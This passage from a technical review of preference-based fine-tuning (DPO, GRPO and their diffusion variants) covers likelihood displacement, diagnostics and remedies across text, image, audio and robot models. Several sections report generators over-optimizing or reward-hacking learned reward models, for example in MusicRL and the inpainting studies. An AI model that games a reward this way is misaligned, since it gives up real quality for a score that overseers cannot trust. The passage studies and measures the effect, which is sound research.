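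Dropping the negative push altogether lowered the average performance of Qwen-Math-1.5B by 1.3%, even though it usually helped the correct responses' probabilities. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens that do the most to lower those probabilities, which improved results for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in language models that use search tools. According to its analysis, incorrect responses do more harm when the model assigns them low probability.

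These experiments all involve text, where two answers may share whole sentences. The same formula applies to image generators trained with Flow-GRPO, but there is a theoretical reason to expect less drag. The gradient of a step's log-probability with respect to the predicted mean is proportional to the random noise that the sampler added. Two images in a group receive independent noise, and independent random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so these gradients are too.

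This protection is incomplete because the images share the network's parameters. If a parameter change can move the predictions in only a few directions, the drag can again be about as large as the lift. Flow-GRPO's main results measure rewards, image quality and diversity, but not whether the high-reward images became more likely. Training already computes the ratio $\rho$ for every step, so developers could check this with little extra computation.

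### When the reward rises and quality falls

The typical failure of this method is over-optimization, which MusicRL measured. Training on the sound-quality reward alone raised predicted quality from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5, but after 10,000 steps the music's scores from the user-preference model began to fall.

The user reward was even easier to over-optimize. Problems appeared in fewer than 2,000 steps, and over-optimizing drastically reduced the music's fit to the prompt. Cideron and colleagues therefore chose early checkpoints, at 2,000 steps for the model trained on the user reward alone and 1,000 for the model trained on the combined rewards.

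A reward that omits part of the task can do more damage. When Ye and colleagues used only the richness reward, LLaVA's DeCapBench score fell from 24.5 to 10.0, well below the untrained model's score. That reward favors captions with more statements, whether or not they are true. The comparison includes benchmark scores but not the reward itself, so it shows that quality fell but not how much the reward rose.

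Quality scores can also fail to detect a loss of variety. When Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, its individual images looked as good as before but varied much less. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached a similar reward and kept its variety, though training took longer. They found that stopping training early was not equivalent to using the penalty.

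A model trained on pairs can still over-optimize a reward model if that reward model ranked the pairs, as happened with music ranked by CLAP. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting, traces reward hacking to reward models' biases about brightness, composition and color. Combining several reward models reduced the effect, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) uses such a combination to build its inpainting models.

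### Cost, data and guarantees

| | Direct training on pairs | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Networks during training | Generator and usually a frozen copy | Also one or more reward models, and a value network for PPO |
| New samples | Optional | Needed throughout |
| Judgments | Usually pairs | Pairs, ratings, marks or automatic checks |
| Guarantee for a judged pair | A small step widens the generator's margin, if its score is exact | A small step widens the reward model's margin, if it learns from pairs |
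| Typical failure | The preferred output becomes less likely | The reward rises while quality falls |

The extra computation can be worthwhile. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO outperformed Flow-DPO by a large margin, even when Flow-DPO also used new samples. Their strongest results came from tasks such as counting objects, where a program can check the answer. The advantage may be smaller when the reward model is a noisy estimate of people's preferences, as in MusicRL.

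A reward model also allows judgments to be reused, since it can score the outputs of later generators, as it did for Muse. But its errors carry over too, and training pushes the generator toward the outputs on which those errors are largest. To address this, PrefPaint uses a bound on the reward model's error to give unfamiliar images less weight. Because the bound applies to the reward model, it does not guarantee that the generator will improve.

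## Checking whether the preferred output gained, and choosing a remedy

To check whether the preferred output became more likely, a developer has to log the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs separately, because the margin and the share of correctly ordered pairs can both grow even when it does not. The DPO loss already computes both scores.

### What to record

The developer first picks two fixed sets of pairs, one from the training data and one held out, and scores both at every checkpoint. The held-out set shows whether a change extends beyond the training pairs. In language models it often does. Yang and colleagues compared likelihoods on test data before and after DPO and found that both the preferred and the rejected replies had become much less likely.

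The average change in log-probability doesn't show how many preferred outputs lost probability, so that share needs to be measured too. If nine outputs in ten each gain 1 unit of log-probability and the tenth loses 20, the average falls by 1.1 even though most outputs gained. Razin and colleagues accordingly define likelihood displacement for single pairs as well as for whole datasets.

If the reference model changes during training, as it does when developers work in rounds, they should still calculate the scores against the original model. Scores against a recent reference show only the latest change, so a slow decline over many rounds could look like a series of harmless dips.

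If a model produces tokens, one can also split the score by token. In *From r to Q* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues put two errors in a summary of a Reddit post, a wrong salary and a wrong job title. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model changed at the wrong words and hardly anywhere else. The same breakdown would show which words of a preferred caption lose probability.

Diffusion models need more care because their scores depend on random draws of timestep and noise. Suppose an image's denoising error has a standard deviation of 0.02 across draws, and training has changed the average error by 0.0001. With 5,000 new draws at each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 0.0004, four times the change. If both checkpoints use the same 5,000 draws, most of the variation cancels. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.001 across those draws, the standard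 error drops to 0.000014. The developer should therefore choose the timesteps and noise once and store them with the pairs.

The results should also be broken down by timestep. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) divided the timesteps into ten intervals and measured implicit rewards on 500 validation pairs in each. The rewards were much smaller at the noisy early steps of generation, which determine an image's layout, so an overall average mostly reflects the later steps, which fill in texture. If the error on preferred images falls by 0.0010 at low noise and rises by 0.0002 at high noise, the average of the two improves by 0.0004 even though the model gets worse at layout.

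### Judging new samples

These scores describe existing outputs, but users will see new ones. At the same checkpoints, the developer should generate samples from a fixed list of prompts and have people compare them with the original model's. An automatic scorer can replace people if it wasn't used in training. For example, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) trains on the 500 images that rank highest on an automatic score, but excludes that score from its win rates and adds a user study.

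The scorer must also distinguish good samples from slightly worse ones. *CAST* (2026) applied PickScore to 307,772 images from four strong recent generators. For each generator, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 5% of the mean, compared with 18% to 23% for GenEval 2, which checks separately whether each element of the prompt is correct in the image. These percentages depend on where each scale has its zero, so they don't prove that PickScore ranks the images badly. But a scorer that gives almost every image the same score may miss a gradual decline in quality.

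### What the denoising score leaves out

The denoising loss is computed without guidance, and how much this matters depends on what training changed. At a guidance weight of 7.5, which Fu and colleagues used for their test images, the sampler multiplies the prediction made with the prompt by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction made without it. If training shifts only the first prediction, a shift of 0.01 moves the guided prediction by 0.075, whereas the same shift in both predictions moves it by only 0.01. The usual check gives the same result in both cases because it measures only the error with the prompt. Measuring the error with a blank prompt as well would distinguish them.

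Probabilities add up to one, so if some outputs lose probability, others must gain it. Denoising losses have no such constraint, and a damaged network can get worse at denoising every image at once. A rise in both losses therefore doesn't show that the model now favors some other kind of image. The only way to find out what it produces is to generate new samples.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tested the denoising score as a measure of the margin. They worked with a diffusion model that generates crystals. Materials scientists and physicists looked at plots of the electron energies in two crystals and chose the one with the flatter band, a feature associated with magnetism and unconventional superconductivity. Instead of retraining the generator, Okabe and colleagues fitted a reward network $r$ to the choices and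 defined a new distribution by reweighting the frozen generator's output:

$$Q(x) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{Z}\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}(x), \qquad \log\frac{Q(x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = r(x) - \log Z$$

$\log Z$ is the same for two crystals with the same number of atoms, so the margin is exactly the difference between their rewards and involves no denoising error.

They list three drawbacks of the margin that Diffusion-DPO uses. The margin depends on the random draw, and for crystals, the part that covers atomic positions has no meaningful scale. The most general drawback is that the derivation of Diffusion-DPO bounds the loss from above but does not bound the margin. Suppose the denoising errors give lower bounds on the log-probability of $-100$ for the preferred output and $-103$ for the rejected one. The margin computed from these bounds is 3, but if the true values are $-100$ and $-98$, the model favors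 the rejected output by 2.

To measure the effect, Okabe and colleagues took 2,714 comparisons that a formula had labeled, reversed a known fraction of the labels, and tried to recover that fraction from each kind of margin:

| Labels reversed | Estimate from the exact margin | Estimate from the denoising margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

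When no labels were reversed, the denoising margin marked 193 comparisons as reversed with more than 95% confidence, while the exact margin marked none with more than 50% confidence. On 3,504 choices made by the experts themselves, the two estimates were 5% and 20%.

This test shows that a denoising margin from one draw is a poor guide to whether a model agrees with a particular label. The margin came from a single diffusion step, and random variation in a margin looks much like random mistakes in the labels. Averaging over many stored draws might remove part of the error, but the test does not show how much of the error comes from this variation and how much from the looseness of the bound.

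Even with an exact margin, the preferred output's probability can still fall. A crystal becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds $\log Z$, and averaging $e^{r}$ over the frozen generator's samples gives an estimate of $Z$. The sampler also only approximates $Q$. At each denoising step, it proposes 32 continuations and picks one at random, favoring those that seem likely to earn a high reward. Excluding ties, a blinded rater, one of the researchers, preferred the resulting crystals to the original generator's in 65% of comparisons.

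### Ranking pairs the model has not seen

Held-out pairs also show whether a model has learned to tell good outputs from bad ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Before DPO training, every pair is a tie, so the accuracy is 0.5.

Some image models stay close to that value. Kang and colleagues used several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set. The win rates compare each version with the original model on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, averaged over five automatic scorers.

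| Training | Ranking accuracy | Win rate of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, public model | 0.483 | 67.1% |
| Diffusion-KTO, public model | 0.507 | 76.5% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 0.507 | 76.8% |
| DSPO | 0.513 | 76.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO with their method | 0.601 | 78.8% |

With 5,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.007, so the public Diffusion-DPO model did slightly worse than chance. A perfect score of 1 is unattainable because people who judge the same Pick-a-Pic pairs again often disagree with the first choice, but a model could still score well above 0.5.

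Noise in the images is probably not the obstacle. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) trained scorers on the internal features of a frozen FLUX.1-dev and reached 70% on heavily noised images. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reached 71.5% with a similar approach, and 72.5% when it combined several noise levels. These tests used other sets of pairs, but they show that a diffusion model's features contain much more information about preferences than the implicit rewards in the table reflect.

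Kang and colleagues replace the reference model with the current one every 32 to 128 steps, and stop once the reference has moved too far from the original. They also give more weight to the noisy timesteps. Updating the reference without this reweighting raised the win rate to 76.8%, from 69.4% in their own run of Diffusion-DPO. They report ranking accuracy only for the full method, so it is unclear which part improved it. Raising the learning rate fivefold was no substitute, as the model collapsed and won only 24% of comparisons.

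A model can evidently produce better images without being able to rank other generators' images. When its held-out accuracy is near 0.5, a rise in the score of preferred images is weak evidence that it has learned the preferences, because the score of rejected images has probably risen about as much.

### Is a fall to be expected?

If the check shows that preferred outputs became less likely, something may or may not be wrong. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that under common conditions the fall is what one should expect. They start from the average implicit reward of outputs that the reference model itself would produce:

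$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The divergence on the right is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so any change to the model lowers this average. Suppose the reference model gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The log-ratios are 0.34, $-0.41$ and $-0.69$. Their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, is $-0.09$, even though the most likely output gained probability.

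Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred outputs before DPO and use the result as the reference. If this fine-tuning fully succeeds, the preferred outputs are typical samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward is then the one in the formula, so it has to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned the model first, the rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. When they skipped that stage, the preferred summaries' rewards stayed above zero. They found a similar pattern with Contrastive Preference Learning on a simulated bin-picking task, where rewards rose when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

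The formula holds whether training improves the model or ruins it, and it allows a fall of any size. It also concerns an average, so individual preferred outputs can still gain. Rafailov and colleagues warn that lowering the probability of all the data in favor of outputs outside it could cause overfitting.

Training the same reference model with a different method tests whether the argument applies. If held-out preferred outputs are typical of the reference model, no method can raise their average log-probability. So if another method does raise it, the outputs were not typical of the reference model, and the formula did not require the fall. The outputs should be held out because a model can always raise the probability of a finite set by memorizing it.

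Similarly, if the reference model has the lowest possible denoising loss on a collection of images, any change to its predictions raises that loss. But Fu and colleagues started from pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5, and with their safeguard the loss on preferred images fell. The pretrained model was therefore not at its minimum for those images, so the rise under plain Diffusion-DPO was not inevitable. Vu and colleagues found similar evidence in speech, where APO-zero raised the probability of the expert speech that DPO had made less likely. Neither group reports whether these outputs were held out of training, so memorization could explain the gains, but that seems unlikely for SD 1.5 because its learning rate was very low.

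TangoFlux is a closer fit, because its pairs consist of clips that the original model generated. Hung and colleagues compare the rise in both losses with Rafailov and colleagues' finding for language models. Still, each preferred clip is the best of five, not a typical sample, so one has to work out what ideal training would do to it. Suppose training multiplies each clip's probability by $e^{u}/Z$, where $u$ is a measure of quality that follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Then $\log Z$ is $s^2/2$, and the best of five clips has an average $u$ of $1.16s$. Its log-probability changes on average by

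$$1.16\,s - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

At $s=1$, the best clip gains 0.66 and the worst loses 1.66. At $s=3$, the best loses 1.0 and the worst loses 8.0. The best clip's gain becomes a loss at about $s=2.3$. Small improvements should thus make the preferred clips more likely, and only a large shift should make them less likely. TangoFlux's losses rose from the first round, so either that round already moved the model a long way or something else contributed, such as drag from the rejected clips or the gap between denoising loss and probability. Guidance complicates this if Hung and colleagues used it to generate the pairs, because the clips would then not be true samples from the reference model.

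### When the fall does damage

On the opposing view, the fall itself destroys quality. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall to DPO, which lowers the rejected response's probability without limit and so also lowers the probability of words that both responses share. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that in image models the pairwise loss can always fall further as the margin grows, so it sets no finite target for either image. Training can therefore keep pushing down an image that loses one noisy comparison, even if it is better than most others for the prompt. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that when both responses in a pair lose probability, responses outside the data must gain it. Those may be worse, but they may also be better than anything in the data.

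The main observations divide as follows:

| Observation | A fall is expected | The fall does damage |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred summaries lose probability only if the model was first fine-tuned on such outputs | Explains it | Does not explain the difference |
| SD 1.5 gets worse at preferred images, and its new images deteriorate | Does not apply, since the loss could fall | Explains it |
| A robot policy gets worse at the preferred actions and almost always fails | Does not apply, since other losses kept the actions likely | Explains it |
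| CosyVoice finds Qwen3-TTS speech less likely but makes fewer errors | Is consistent with it, but did not require the fall | Does not explain it |
| TangoFlux's losses rise while its benchmark scores improve | Explains it in part | Does not explain it |
| GPT-SoVITS finds recordings more likely under APO-zero but makes more errors on LibriTTS | Does not explain it | Does not explain it |

Outside text, the argument from the formula covers few of the measured cases, because the reference model seldom matched the preferred outputs. Even so, an avoidable fall in the preferred score isn't always harmful. CosyVoice improved despite one, so a fall is a reason to inspect the samples but doesn't show that they got worse.

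### Several remedies on one pair

Most remedies change the balance between the two gradients in an update, and a single pair is enough to compare them. Let the preferred output's loss have a gradient of squared length 1 and the rejected output's a gradient of squared length 5, with an inner product of 2. Gradients of $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ fit this description. A step of size $h$ that multiplies the rejected gradient by $\lambda$ changes the two losses by approximately

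$$\Delta L_w = -h\,(1 - 2\lambda), \qquad \Delta L_l = -h\,(2 - 5\lambda)$$

A negative change means the model has improved on that output. The margin changes by $\Delta L_l - \Delta L_w$, leaving out the factor $\beta$.

| Update | Preferred loss | Rejected loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | $+h$ | $+3h$ | $+2h$ |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0 | $+0.5h$ | $+0.5h$ |
| $\lambda = 0.45$ | $-0.1h$ | $+0.25h$ | $+0.35h$ |
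| $\lambda = 0.2$ | $-0.6h$ | $-h$ | $-0.4h$ |
| Rejected gradient dropped, $\lambda = 0$ | $-h$ | $-2h$ | $-h$ |
| Plain DPO plus an equally weighted loss on the preferred output | 0 | $+h$ | $+h$ |

Plain DPO makes the model worse at both outputs. Halving the rejected gradient is just enough to keep the model from getting worse at the preferred output, and dropping it helps the preferred output most but shrinks the margin. Multiplying the rejected gradient by a factor between 0.4 and 0.5 makes the model better at the preferred output and worse at the rejected one, as individual monotonicity requires. Such a range exists for any pair unless the two gradients point in the same direction. When their inner product is positive, the range runs from the inner product divided by the rejected gradient's squared length to the preferred gradient's squared length divided by the inner product. When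 it is zero or negative, plain DPO already meets the requirement.

The safeguard of Fu and colleagues computes the upper end of this range and then reduces it by a fraction, the slack. With exact gradients, a slack of 0.2 would give a $\lambda$ of 0.4 here. Their SDXL setting of 0.6 would give 0.2, at which the margin on this pair shrinks, but part of that slack covers the error of their faster approximation. Some slack is useful even with exact gradients, because these figures ignore curvature. If the preferred loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, the step with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises that loss by $h^2/8$ instead of leaving it unchanged.

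ACPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, starts with the full DPO push and reduces it only when a pair reaches its target margin, so early updates can be as harmful as the one in the first row of the table. Their analysis covers the case where the rejected reward is negative. When it is positive, the formula can reduce the push on the rejected response to its minimum while the pair is still far below its target. For example, with a target of 10, a preferred reward of 2 and a rejected reward of 1, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of $-8$, which the lower limit raises to 0 (or to 0.3 with the limits they used in training).

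Once the rejected action's error passes the cap that Rho and colleagues used for robot policies, the main term's update is the one in the $\lambda = 0$ row. This update improves the model on both actions, which can bring the error back below the cap and restore the full push.

If DPO's weight on the pair is $w$ and a fixed extra loss on the preferred output has weight $r$, the preferred output's loss changes in proportion to $w - r$. The extra loss therefore keeps the preferred output's loss from rising only if $r$ is at least $w$. In mDPO, the anchor's weight grows as the preferred output's reward falls. With the anchor's target at zero, its weight is at least as large as DPO's whenever the rejected output's reward is zero or negative, which is enough to keep the preferred output's loss from rising for this pair.

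### Choosing among them

The choice of remedy depends on what the check found. If preferred outputs lose probability and new samples get worse, the most direct remedy is to reduce how strongly the loss pushes down the rejected output. If the preferred score holds steady while the rejected score falls without limit, a cap or a regularizer fits better, as it did for the flow-matching robot policy of Wu and colleagues. If the preferred score rises but the samples get worse, the preferred outputs may be poor, and no change to the loss will fix that. If the samples are improving and the preferred score has stopped falling, a remedy may be unnecessary.

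Guidance avoids the need to choose a training weight by applying the comparison during generation instead of training. Rho and colleagues prove that increasing the guidance weight never lowers the average utility of a policy's attempts, where utility is the quality that the user's preferences reflect. As the weight increases, average utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an attempt's utility and the logarithm of a factor that rises with utility. This covariance cannot be negative because the two quantities rise together. The proof assumes that the sampler follows the guided distribution exactly, which real samplers do not. It also covers only the preferred quality, so guiding a robot to lift an object higher can also make it drop the object more often.

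The table applies when steps are small. Except in the rows for the cap, new pairs and guidance, its guarantees cover an update on one pair, and updates on other pairs could still interfere.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs with very similar outputs | Nothing, but it lowers the risk | Less data, and a pass to measure similarity |
| Fixed lower weight on the rejected output (DPO-Shift, CPL) | The preferred output does not lose if the weight is below the pair's safe limit | A smaller margin, and a weight to tune |
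| ACPO | Nothing before the target margin; less drag afterwards | A target to tune |
| Safeguard with exact gradients | The preferred loss does not rise at the sampled timestep and noise | 72% more time and 11% more memory on SD 1.5 |
| Safeguard with prediction errors | Nothing strict, though it closely tracked the exact version | Almost no computation, but a slack to tune |
| Anchor (mDPO) | The preferred output does not lose if the anchor's extra push outweighs the drag | A smaller margin on some pairs |
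| Fixed loss on the preferred output (TangoFlux) | The same, but the push is often too weak early in training | A weight to tune |
| Matched loss on the preferred output (Reg-DPO) | The preferred output does not lose if the inner product is at most twice its squared gradient length | Almost none |
| Cap on the rejected error | The average preferred error rises by less than the cap in each round, if the loss ends below its starting value | A cap to tune, and less learning from rejected outputs |
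| Regularizer and supervised loss (FlowPRO) | The regularizer discourages extreme rewards; protection of the preferred action depends on the supervised weight | Two weights to tune |
| New pairs in each round | Nothing about the old preferred outputs | Repeated generation and judging |
| Guidance during generation | Average utility does not fall, under ideal sampling | Extra predictions at every step |
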